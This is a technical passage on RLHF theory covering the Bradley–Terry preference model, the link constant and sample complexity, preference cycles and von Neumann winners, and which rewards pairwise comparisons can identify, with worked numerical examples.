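The two assumptions also affect the sample size separately. For linear rewards, the sample size Zhu and colleagues require contains the factor e^(4LB), where LB limits the size of the reward. Zhan and colleagues calculate that their bound, applied to the same case, contains e^(2r_max), where r_max, the highest reward of any trajectory, is at most LB. Dropping linearity does not increase the exponential factor, because that factor comes from the sigmoid.

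### Log-odds must add up

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring a to b, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal the reward difference r(a) − r(b). Reward differences add along a chain, so log-odds must add too:

log-odds(a over c) = log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c).

Suppose that people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of about 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of a over c must be about 2, which is a preference of 88%. If people preferred a to c 75% or 97% of the time instead, no reward function would fit all three preferences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example in which preferences of 70% and 80% imply one of 90.3%.

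The Bradley–Terry restriction helps a learner even without any assumption about the form of the reward. A set of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, but 99 reward differences determine all their preference probabilities. Comparing response a with b and b with c therefore also gives information about how a compares with c.

Log-odds add only under the sigmoid link, and other links impose other rules. Wang and colleagues show that a link made of straight segments fits the same three probabilities (70%, 80% and 90.3%) with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, where the sigmoid needs 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Both sets have the same order, but the gap between the top two rewards is 67% of the gap between the bottom two in the first set and 61% in the second. If log-odds fail to add, that is evidence against the sigmoid, but another link might still fit.

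Testing the rule requires labeling the same pairs many times. If the true preference for a over c were 80% instead of the predicted 88%, each of the three pairs would need about 200 labels for the discrepancy to reach two standard errors. A dataset with one label per pair does not allow this test directly, although one can still check how well a fitted model predicts new labels.

### The link constant

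To estimate a reward difference, the learner has to work backwards from a preference probability. This is easy where the link is steep and hard where it is flat. The link constant κ is one over the smallest slope of the link across the possible reward differences. The slope of the sigmoid is

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(2 + e^x + e^(−x)),

and, as *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes, it falls as the difference grows in either direction. If R is the largest reward difference, then κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R). Equivalently, κ = 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better trajectory wins the most one-sided comparison.

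| Largest difference R | Better trajectory wins | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

In the main theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to κ². An error in a preference probability can produce an error κ times as large in the reward. Since the error in the probability shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons, the learner needs κ² times as many comparisons to offset this increase.

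When one trajectory almost always wins, comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. With a reward difference of 5, the worse trajectory wins about once in 149 comparisons, and with a difference of 6, about once in 404. In 100 comparisons, the better trajectory would win every time with probability 51% in the first case and 78% in the second, so a perfect record does little to distinguish the two differences. Differences of 0 and 1 are much easier to tell apart, because the win rates are 50% and 73%. Comparisons carry information about the size of a difference only because people sometimes choose the worse trajectory. If they never did, comparisons would reveal only the order of the trajectories.

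For a single pair, κ² overstates the number of comparisons needed. Near-certain labels also vary less, and for the sigmoid the variance of a label equals the slope of the link, so the number of comparisons needed to measure a difference of R to a given precision grows in proportion to κ. Some analyses achieve part of this improvement. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses two options to compare and scores them with a neural network. Its bound on regret, the total reward lost over T rounds, has a factor of √κ where earlier work had κ. This corresponds to needing a number of comparisons proportional to κ instead of κ². The dependence on R is still exponential.

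### Why long trajectories make it worse

If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H. κ² then grows roughly as e^(2H), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this exponential dependence for "dense" rewards, where most steps contribute to the total. It does not arise if the total stays within fixed limits, for example when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

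Dividing all rewards by H does not remove the problem, because rewards in the Bradley–Terry model are on a log-odds scale, so smaller rewards predict less consistent choices. R grows with length only if people become more certain when they compare longer trajectories. If no preference probability exceeds 99%, R is at most 4.6 and κ at most about 101, whatever the length.

High certainty about which response is preferred is common in some uses of language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of questions with a unique correct solution, where one response can win almost every comparison. Offline methods train on fixed comparisons and cannot avoid such pairs, so their bounds often grow exponentially with R_max, the limit on the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference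 Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) quotes an earlier offline guarantee in which the loss is proportional to e^(2R_max)/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. For a fixed loss, the number of comparisons this guarantee requires is therefore proportional to e^(4R_max).

### Comparing single actions

One remedy is to ask people about smaller decisions. In the action-level model of Zhan and colleagues, a person sees one state and two possible actions, and prefers a₁ to a₀ with probability

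Φ(Q⋆(s, a₁) − Q⋆(s, a₀)).

Q⋆ is the optimal Q-function, as in the action comparisons of Zhu and colleagues. Subtracting the state's value, V⋆(s), from the Q⋆ values of both actions leaves their difference unchanged, so the learner can use the advantage A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The link constant then depends on the range of the advantage, which can be much smaller than the range of total rewards.

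For example, suppose a robot walks for 100 steps and can earn up to 1 point per step. If the worst misstep loses it 2 points before it recovers, the advantage stays between −2 and 0, and κ² is about 91. For comparisons of complete walks, where R could be 100, κ² would be about 10⁸⁷. This reduction in κ² disappears when mistakes are irreversible. If the robot can fall at the first step and earn nothing afterwards, one action can lose the whole reward.

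The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues fits the advantage function at each step by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its guarantee holds even if the data miss states that the optimal policy does not visit, whereas Zhu and colleagues offer no guarantee for such data with this kind of feedback. But the guarantee requires a "soft margin", meaning that the optimal policy seldom reaches states where another action is only slightly worse than the best one. Formally, the probability of a gap between 0 and α must be at most (α/α₀)^β for some positive α₀ and β. The number of comparisons then grows as 1/ε³ if β = 1 and as 1/ε² if β = 2. If there is a minimum gap between the best action and every other, it grows only as 1/ε.

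The result also assumes that rewards add over steps, which excludes the general trajectory-wise rewards that motivated the rest of the paper. One could restore additivity by putting the whole history into the state, as happens automatically when a language model generates text, but the data would then have to cover histories. The bound on the loss is proportional to the number of actions, which is tens of thousands when each action is a token. Annotators also face a harder question, because to compare two next words according to Q⋆ they would have to foresee the best possible continuation of each.

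### Choosing a stronger opponent

An online learner can keep its comparisons informative by choosing which responses to compare. But many online methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the initial model. As the policy improves, its responses win nearly every time, so the labels stop being useful for improving it further.

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, trains policies in stages against increasingly strong opponents. In each stage, it fixes one policy as the opponent and trains a second policy to beat it about as often as the optimal policy would. The trained policy becomes the next opponent. The proof uses a bound for responses that are at most one unit of reward better than the opponent's. For these responses, the reward lost relative to the best response is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability. If the opponent is weak, the trained policy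 may be far from optimal at the end of the stage, but it still beats the opponent by a constant amount of reward, so about R stages are enough.

The total number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and κ² is 485 million. For R = 5, however, R⁷ is about 78,000 and κ² is only 23,000. The comparison is rough because the bounds omit different constants, but it suggests that the R⁷ bound is better when preferences are very one-sided.

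The main theorem assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Chen and colleagues say that an appendix extends the theorem to more general classes. Their analysis treats a response as one action, so the reward can depend on the complete text, but they leave token-level decisions and multi-turn conversations to future work.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts after three rounds, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A separate test of DPO supports the explanation about opponents. The final model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each training comparison came from the current policy,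 and 89.4% of the time when one came from the starting model. The differences in both tests are small. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments do not show whether human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Later work also measures success by the shortfall in win probability, but does not always remove κ. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still uses a theoretical bonus for exploring uncertain responses that is proportional to one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid. The practical version replaces that factor with a scale estimated from past comparisons.

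Two papers from September 2026 return to measuring regret in reward and allow general reward classes. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that first picks the action with the highest estimated reward, then picks an opponent that also has a high estimated reward and on which the plausible reward functions disagree. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) chooses both actions together, based on the sum of their estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. In both methods, the two chosen actions become good as learning proceeds, so their rewards are close and the sigmoid is near its steepest point.

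Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound regret by a leading term that grows as √T and does not depend on κ, plus a term κΓ_T that grows more slowly with T. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward, which applies when T is large enough for the second term to be negligible. With κ = 22,000 and all other factors set to 1, the second term is larger until T reaches about 485 million rounds. The bound of Zhang and colleagues has a similar structure, in that the number of rounds with large errors is exponential in the reward range but only logarithmic in T.

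The two papers disagree about a proof technique by Bakhtiari and colleagues that analyzes rounds with small and large errors separately. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that, in the technique's original form, the loss before the estimates become accurate can grow in proportion to T, which would make the guarantee meaningless. Zhang and colleagues adapt the technique and claim a logarithmic bound on the corresponding rounds for their own algorithm.

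### When preferences form a cycle

All these methods assume that a reward exists. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. With any increasing link function that gives equal rewards a 50% chance, the first two preferences require r(A) > r(B) > r(C), and the third requires r(C) > r(A). No scalar reward can satisfy both conditions, even an arbitrary function of the trajectory.

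Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward function fits the pooled labels, even though each annotator's ranking fits one.

The Bradley–Terry fit to the 70% cycle depends on which pairs are in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, maximum likelihood gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, although the true figure is 30%. More labels on the same pairs would reduce the estimated uncertainty of that prediction without correcting it.

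There is much less evidence on how often preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model than there is theory about such violations. Wang and colleagues cite psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive. Those experiments are a reason to consider cycles, but they do not measure how often cycles occur when people or models judge language model outputs. Milder violations, where the order is consistent but the log-odds are not additive, would also matter for methods that rely on the size of reward differences.

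*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that if the best Bradley–Terry fit is wrong by up to γ for some pair, the number of random comparisons needed for n items rises from order n log n/Δ² to about n²/γ², where Δ describes the separation between items. For 1,000 items, n log n is about 7,000 and n² is a million. The n² factor is plausible if the learner must check every pair separately. But n²/γ² grows without limit as γ approaches zero, so it cannot describe a learner that only needs predictions accurate to within γ. For such a learner, a slightly wrong model may still be the better choice.

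### A game in place of a reward

If there is no reward to maximise, the learner needs another definition of a good policy. Wang and colleagues describe preferences by a function M[τ, τ′], the probability that a person prefers τ to τ′, and assume no further structure. They imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its trajectory to the other player's. A von Neumann winner, which some papers call a Nash policy, is a policy that both players can use in equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching. It always exists, and its trajectories are preferred to those of any other policy at least half the time on average.

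In the 70% cycle, the von Neumann winner picks A, B and C with probability one third each. Its win rate against A is the average of 50%, 30% and 70%, which is 50%, and the same holds against B and C. Any policy that always gives the same response loses 70% of comparisons against the response that beats it.

The result is less obvious when the preferences differ in strength. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would rank A first because it has the most wins. The von Neumann winner assigns probability two thirds to C and one sixth each to A and B. A's large margin over B does not make A the most likely choice, because an opponent who knows that A is the usual choice can answer with C.

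Wang and colleagues turn the search for this policy into a standard problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each of two players controls an independent copy of the MDP and sees only that copy's history. When both episodes end, a person compares the two trajectories. In any equilibrium of this game, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner for the original problem.

If the preference depends only on the final states, as when a person judges how clean a kitchen is at the end, existing algorithms can play the game. Each player runs an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes, and receives 1 at the end for winning or 0 for losing. With S states and A actions, about S²AH³/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of equilibrium. Linear MDPs with d features need about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ comparisons under this approach, so halving ε multiplies the number by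 128.

For preferences that depend on complete trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm that keeps a set of preference functions and transition models consistent with the data. Their bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε². It does not include κ explicitly, because the goal is a win probability and preferences don't have to be converted back into rewards. But κ can still affect the bound indirectly through the eluder dimension, a measure of how hard a class of functions is to explore. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that this dimension necessarily grows with κ for linear rewards passed through a sigmoid.

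Without a reward, the learner must model pairs of trajectories instead of scoring each one separately, and 100 responses again have up to 4,950 unrelated preference probabilities. The policy may also have to randomise between responses. Wang and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for final-state preferences in tabular or linear problems, and they leave open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find a von Neumann winner.

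The game also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, so its solution can differ from the policy with the highest average reward even when a reward exists. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The first has the higher average reward, 2 against 1. But under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the outcome of the second action 58% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always chooses the second. Wang and colleagues note that the two goals agree if a reward exists and transitions are deterministic. Transitions are deterministic when a language model writes a single response, but not in a conversation where the user's replies are uncertain.

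## Which rewards comparisons can identify

Even if preferences come from a reward, comparisons cannot determine it completely. Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory leaves every difference r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) unchanged. Every preference probability therefore stays the same, and no number of labels could reveal the change.

Two rewards are indistinguishable if, for each pair of trajectories in the data, they give the same preference probability. When the link function is known and strictly increasing, this means that they give the same reward difference for each compared pair. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "observationally equivalent" for models that produce the same distribution of labels. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every candidate reward that is indistinguishable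 from the true one. This definition ignores sampling error by assuming that the learner knows the exact preference probability of each compared pair. If a quantity is not identifiable, learning it requires further assumptions or different data.

### Reward, ranking and best policy

A learner usually needs the reward only to find a good policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) divides all reward functions into groups that a given kind of data cannot tell apart. The data are sufficient for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if all rewards in the same group give the same answer. Adding 5 to every trajectory's reward is harmless because it changes neither the ranking of trajectories nor the best policy.

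Knowing how outcomes rank is not always enough to find the best policy. Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. A safe action always leads to B, while a gamble leads to A or C with equal probability. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. Under the first set, the gamble is better because it averages 1.5. Under the second, the gamble averages only 0.75, so the safe action is better.

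Error-free labels reveal only the ranking, so they do not determine this choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B 88% of the time with the first set of rewards and 62% with the second, so noisy labels do determine it. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can contain strictly more information than error-free ones for this reason, but they warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

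Error-free answers can also be enough if people compare gambles over trajectories instead of single trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that if people always prefer the gamble with the higher average reward, their choices determine the reward of each trajectory up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. Neither changes which policy has the highest average reward. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the ranking of trajectories alone is enough to identify the best policy, because that policy produces the top-ranked trajectory.

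### A separate reward for every trajectory

With a general trajectory-wise reward, each trajectory has its own unknown reward. The comparisons form a graph with a point for each trajectory and a line between any two that people compared. Because reward differences add along a chain of lines, the comparisons determine all rewards in a connected group up to one additive constant.

The constants of separate groups are independent, because raising every reward in one group by the same amount changes no compared difference. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can therefore rank items in different groups. A trajectory that nobody has compared forms its own group, so its reward could be anything.

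Language model data normally fall into at least one group per prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The missing constants do not affect the policy, because it does not control which prompt it receives, but they prevent comparisons of reward between prompts. If an answer to one user's question has a learned reward of 3 and an answer to another user's question has a learned reward of 1, that is not evidence that the first user was better served. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions more generally that optimising preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation.

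The constants matter when the policy can choose between groups. Suppose a robot can take a tunnel or a bridge, and annotators compare tunnel trips only with each other and bridge trips only with each other. We can learn the best trip of each kind from these comparisons, but not which of those two trips is better. Enough labels on a single pair, one tunnel trip and one bridge trip, would supply the missing constant.

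A connected comparison graph makes the reward differences identifiable, but the graph's shape affects how precisely a finite sample determines them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison is a resistor between two items. When the graph is well connected and the rewards lie in a bounded range, the main term in their error bound for the difference between two items' rewards grows with the square root of the network's resistance between those items.

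Connecting 1,024 trajectories requires at least 1,023 compared pairs. These pairs can link every other trajectory to one reference trajectory or form a single chain, and both designs identify the same reward differences. With m labels per pair, the resistance between any two non-reference trajectories in the first design is 2/m. The resistance between the ends of the chain is 1,023/m, which makes the square-root resistance term about 23 times as large.

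Even when the reward differences are identifiable, a finite sample can fail to give a usable estimate. If one trajectory has won all its comparisons, maximum likelihood pushes its estimated reward towards infinity. Bong and Rinaldo recall the classical condition for a unique finite estimate: however the compared items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

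### Directions that no comparison touches

For a linear reward, two weight vectors θ and θ′ are indistinguishable exactly when

⟨θ − θ′, x⟩ = 0

for every feature difference x between compared trajectories. These are the directions in which the data covariance Σ_D is zero. If the compared differences span all d directions, θ is fully identified.

The learner can then also infer the rewards of trajectories outside the data, up to the common constant, by combining the feature differences between compared trajectories, as Chen and Tan do. It cannot do this with a general trajectory-wise reward.

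Comparisons give no information about the reward weights in some directions. Suppose a response's features are the shares of its text that contain facts, examples and advice, which always sum to 1. The differences between two responses' features then sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change any comparison. Requiring the weights to sum to zero selects one vector from each set of equivalent vectors without excluding any possible preference.

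The same issue arises when each item has its own Bradley–Terry parameter. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) considers constraints of the form α₁β₁ + … + α_nβ_n = 0, where β_i is the parameter of item i. If the win condition above holds, any such constraint gives a unique estimate as long as the α_i do not sum to zero. For example, one can set the sum of the parameters or a single item's parameter to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions that one can instead interpret a learned reward only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

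A normalization can be harmful if the compared pairs never differ in the normalized direction but other possible pairs do. Suppose that responses differ in length and accuracy, but annotators compare only responses of equal length. Their comparisons don't identify the weight on length, although it could decide which response is best. Setting that weight to zero would assume that people do not care about length. The formula for the unidentified directions is the same as before, so it can't distinguish this case from a harmless one, and one has to check whether pairs outside the data would differ in that direction.

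More informative labels can leave other ambiguities. Drago and colleagues let annotators label two trajectories as incomparable when each is better on a different objective, such as speed or safety. Their model has several linear rewards, but each label depends only on the sum and the spread of the reward differences, so different sets of rewards can produce the same labels. Identifying this model with k features requires at least k(k+1)/2 distinct feature differences, or 55 for 10 features, compared with 10 for an ordinary linear reward.

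Even then, the labels fully identify only the sum of the objectives. They identify the differences between objectives up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which, but with three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the data equally well. All of these rewards have the same sum, so the learner can find the policies that maximize it without knowing the separate objectives.

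### The same total from different steps

With an additive reward, comparisons of complete trajectories can determine the total rewards while leaving the step rewards unknown. In a two-step episode, one can add c to every reward at the first step and subtract c from every reward at the second:

r′₁(s₁, a₁) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + c and r′₂(s₂, a₂) = r₂(s₂, a₂) − c.

Every trajectory keeps its total, so no comparison of complete trajectories can detect the change.

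The amount moved between steps can also depend on the state. Choose any number Φ_h(s) for each state s at each step h, with Φ_{H+1} = 0 after the last step, and let

r′_h = r_h(s_h, a_h) + Φ_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − Φ_h(s_h).

These Φ_h are unrelated to the link function. In the sum over steps, each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the new total is r(τ) − Φ₁(s₁). If all episodes start in the same state, this subtracts the same constant from every trajectory's total. The two-step example is the case Φ₁ = 0 and Φ₂ = c.

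This transformation is called potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves optimal policies. Reinforcement learning researchers use it to give an agent earlier rewards without changing what it should do. In reward learning, the learner cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by this transformation.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the Bradley–Terry probabilities for all pairs of possible trajectories, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity, apart from the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach. Their setting has infinite trajectories with discounted rewards, but the argument also works for H steps. Suppose that the totals under r and r′ differ by the same constant on every trajectory. Among trajectories that reach a state s at step h in the same way, the difference that arises before s is the same, so the difference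 that arises afterwards must be the same too. This remaining difference depends only on s and is the potential Φ_h(s). The change in a step's reward is the potential before the step minus the potential after it.

Skalse and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the next state. Most of the papers on sample size let a step reward depend only on the current state and action, which rules out some of these transformations when the next state is random. When transitions are deterministic, the current state and action determine the next state, so every choice of Φ_h is possible.

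All totals shift by the same amount, so the values of all policies do too, and the learner can optimise any of the equivalent rewards in the same environment. Step rewards learned from comparisons of complete trajectories are less reliable for other purposes. For example, a low score at one step doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake there, because another reward with the same totals could put the low score at a different step.

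The ambiguity can also matter after the environment changes. Suppose the left road leads to a warehouse and the right road to a shop, and a delivery is worth 3 at the warehouse and 1 at the shop. A learned reward might give 3 for turning left, 1 for turning right and nothing for the delivery, so each trip has the same total under both rewards. If roadworks then swap the destinations, the true reward favours turning right, but the learned one still favours turning left. Comparing trips under both road layouts would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest combining data from several environments.

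Skalse and colleagues show that if people can compare trajectory fragments of any length, the labels determine the reward of every possible transition. Their proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which is a strange question to ask an annotator. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes no comparison. But in a task that can end early, adding a large positive constant makes it worthwhile to keep the episode going. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of limits on fragment length for future work.

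Comparisons can leave more of the reward unidentified than shaping alone accounts for if actions at different steps always vary together in the data, or if step rewards are combined by a nonlinear rule, as Ren and Xie show.

### Two steps and two actions

The smallest case in which additivity and a general reward differ has two steps, with action 0 or 1 at each. Suppose that the state at the second step does not record the first action. There are four trajectories: 00, 01, 10 and 11. An additive reward satisfies

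r(11) = r(10) + r(01) − r(00),

because, as in the light-and-button example, r(11) + r(00) and r(10) + r(01) contain the same four step rewards. If comparisons among the first three trajectories show that 01 is one unit better than 00 and that 10 is two units better, then 11 must be three units better. The learner can predict that 11 beats 10 in 73% of comparisons without anyone having compared them. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the same data are compatible with every value of r(11).

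Let the reward be 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The rewards of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 1, 0, 0 and 1, which violate the equation. Up to a constant, every additive reward in this example has the form ua₁ + va₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions. Suppose the data contain all six pairs of trajectories equally often. Changing the first action from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 1 when the second action is 0 and raises it by 1 when the second action is 1. These two effects cancel in the fit, and the same happens for changes to the second action. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to u = v = 0, which gives all four trajectories the same reward and predicts a preference probability of 50% for every comparison.

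Unlike in the light-and-button example, a Markov policy can earn the full reward here by choosing 0 at both steps. The learner fails only because its class of rewards cannot express that 00 is better than 01. A learner that fitted a separate reward to each trajectory would identify this, since 00 beats 01 in 73% of comparisons.

### Counting what comparisons can determine

Suppose an episode has H steps with two actions each. A general reward assigns a number to each of the 2^H trajectories, and comparisons can determine these numbers up to a common additive constant, so 2^H − 1 numbers are identifiable. If the reward is additive and the state records nothing about earlier actions, there are 2H step rewards. Comparisons determine only the difference between the two actions' rewards at each step, so H numbers are identifiable.

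The result changes if the state contains all earlier actions, as it does when a language model generates text. Each step then has a separate pair of rewards for every possible history, which makes 2^(H+1) − 2 step rewards in total. Shaping can assign a potential to each of the 2^H − 1 histories, which leaves 2^H − 1 identifiable numbers, as many as for a general reward. The table gives the counts for H = 10.

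| Reward | Unknown numbers | Not identifiable | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, state omits earlier actions | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Additive, state contains all earlier actions | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| General | 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |

With an additive reward, ten well-chosen pairs are enough to identify every trajectory's total reward up to a constant. For example, annotators could compare the trajectory of ten 0s with each of the ten trajectories that contain a single 1. Identifying a general reward takes at least 1,023 different pairs, because fewer pairs cannot connect all 1,024 trajectories. At H = 20, the numbers are 20 and 1,048,575. The additive model needs far fewer comparisons because it assumes that the effect of each action does not depend on the other actions.

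Linearity can reduce the count in the same way even when the reward is not additive. If the learner has a feature that records whether the two actions match, comparing 00 with 01 identifies that feature's weight, and therefore the reward of 11 relative to the other trajectories.

### When no candidate fits

If the true reward is outside the learner's class, the model is misspecified, and maximum likelihood has no true reward to find. For one pair, let p be the true probability that the first trajectory wins and q the probability that the fitted model assigns to this. The expected loss is

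−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the label, the unavoidable loss from its randomness, and KL(p ‖ q) is the additional loss from using q in place of p. Only the KL term depends on the candidate reward. As the data grow, maximum likelihood converges to the candidates with the smallest average KL divergence over the pairs that people compare. This minimum is zero if the class contains the true reward. If the true reward is the matching reward and the model is additive, the minimum is about 0.074 with balanced data, and more labels do not reduce it.

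Drago and colleagues give a finite-sample version of this result for their model with two or more objectives. If the labels come from a process outside the model, the KL divergence between the true and fitted label distributions is at most the smallest divergence that any candidate achieves plus a term that shrinks as 1/√N. More data reduce only the second term. The bound covers label prediction on pairs like those in the data, so it does not directly limit how much reward the chosen policy loses.

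With a misspecified model, the choice of pairs also affects what the estimates converge to, as it did when the preferences formed a cycle. The table shows the rewards an additive model learns from unlimited comparisons when the true reward is 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. All rewards are relative to 00, so the true values for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, −1, −1 and 0.

| Pairs in the data | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
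|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 against 01 or 10 in 90% of comparisons, 11 against 01 or 10 in 10% | 0 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −1.55 |
| Only pairs among 00, 01 and 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the second row, 11 is tied for best, but the model ranks it last because the comparisons with 00 outweigh those with 11. In the third row, the model fits every compared pair perfectly and is wrong only in its predictions for 11, so held-out labels on the same pairs would not reveal the error.

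In the last two rows, the learner would still choose 00, which is optimal, so a wrong reward does not always lead to a bad policy. But suppose the reward is 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match. With data only on 00, 01 and 10, the rewards relative to 00 are 0, 1 and 1, so the additive model predicts 2 for 11. The learner then chooses 11, whose true reward is 0. As in the earlier example of response length, pessimism does not prevent this error when there is enough data.

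Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner correctly models the process that generates the data, and leave misspecification to future work. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that guarantees for maximum likelihood may fail if people do not follow the assumed preference model. They instead use linear constraints to describe a set of rewards that agree with the comparisons, without assuming a link function.

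This protects against a wrong link, but their rewards are still sums over steps. In the matching example, suppose the constraints require the trajectory that usually wins to have a total reward at least as high as its rival's. Comparing 00 with 10 requires u ≤ 0, and comparing 11 with 01 requires u ≥ 0, so u = 0. The same reasoning gives v = 0, and the only additive reward left is again the constant one.

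One can test additivity directly by changing one action while holding the others fixed. In the two-step case, an additive reward implies that 10 beats 00 as often as 11 beats 01, because both pairs differ only in the first action. Under the matching reward, these probabilities are 27% and 73%. With 20 labels for each pair, the expected gap is more than three standard errors. But the test requires comparisons that include 11, and it checks only one combination of actions. With ten steps, additivity imposes 1,013 independent restrictions on the rewards, so a few such tests can reveal a violation but cannot rule out others.

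## Learning a general trajectory reward from fixed data

A reward on the whole trajectory makes planning harder, even when the learner knows the reward exactly. In the light-and-button example, the last action has to match a colour that the second state does not record, so every Markov policy earns ½ on average, while a policy with memory can earn 1.

### Why the Bellman recursion fails

For additive rewards, the learner can find the best policy with the Bellman recursion,

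Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[max_{a′} Q_{h+1}(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the value after the last step is zero. In the light-and-button example, this recursion already fails at the last step, where it has to start. Pressing red in the second state is worth 1 after a red light and 0 after a blue one, so Q₂ would need two values for the same state and action. Using their average gives ½ for both buttons, and the recursion then arrives at ½ as the best possible value.

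Averaging also fails when the reward depends on the agent's earlier actions. In the two-step problem above, where matching actions earn a reward of 1, the average reward for choosing 0 at the second step is the probability that the policy chose 0 at the first. Backward recursion determines the second step's policy before the first's, so it cannot compute this average.

Offline algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning usually build pessimism into the same recursion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard method, pessimistic value iteration, which computes

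Q̂_h(s, a) = r̂_h(s, a) + P̂_h V̂_{h+1}(s, a) − Γ_h(s, a).

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of the next state. The penalty Γ_h grows with the uncertainty about the current state and action. A general trajectory reward has no per-step estimate r̂_h to put into this formula, so the learner has to apply pessimism to whole policies.

### The history as the state

Treating the whole history (s₁, a₁, …, s_h) as the state at step h restores the recursion. The last history and the last action make up the complete trajectory, so the last step can have the full reward r(τ) and all earlier steps zero reward. In the light-and-button example, the second state splits into separate histories for red and blue. The recursion assigns each a value of 1 and finds the policy with memory.

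The difficulty is the number of histories. With S states and A actions, there are S^h · A^(h−1) possible histories at step h, so each further step multiplies the number by S · A. If S = 10 and A = 4, the ordinary recursion covers 10 states at every step, while the recursion over histories covers 400 histories at the second step and about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ at the tenth. But some rewards need only a short summary of the history, such as the colour of the light, and certain aggregation rules also allow a Bellman recursion without the full history.

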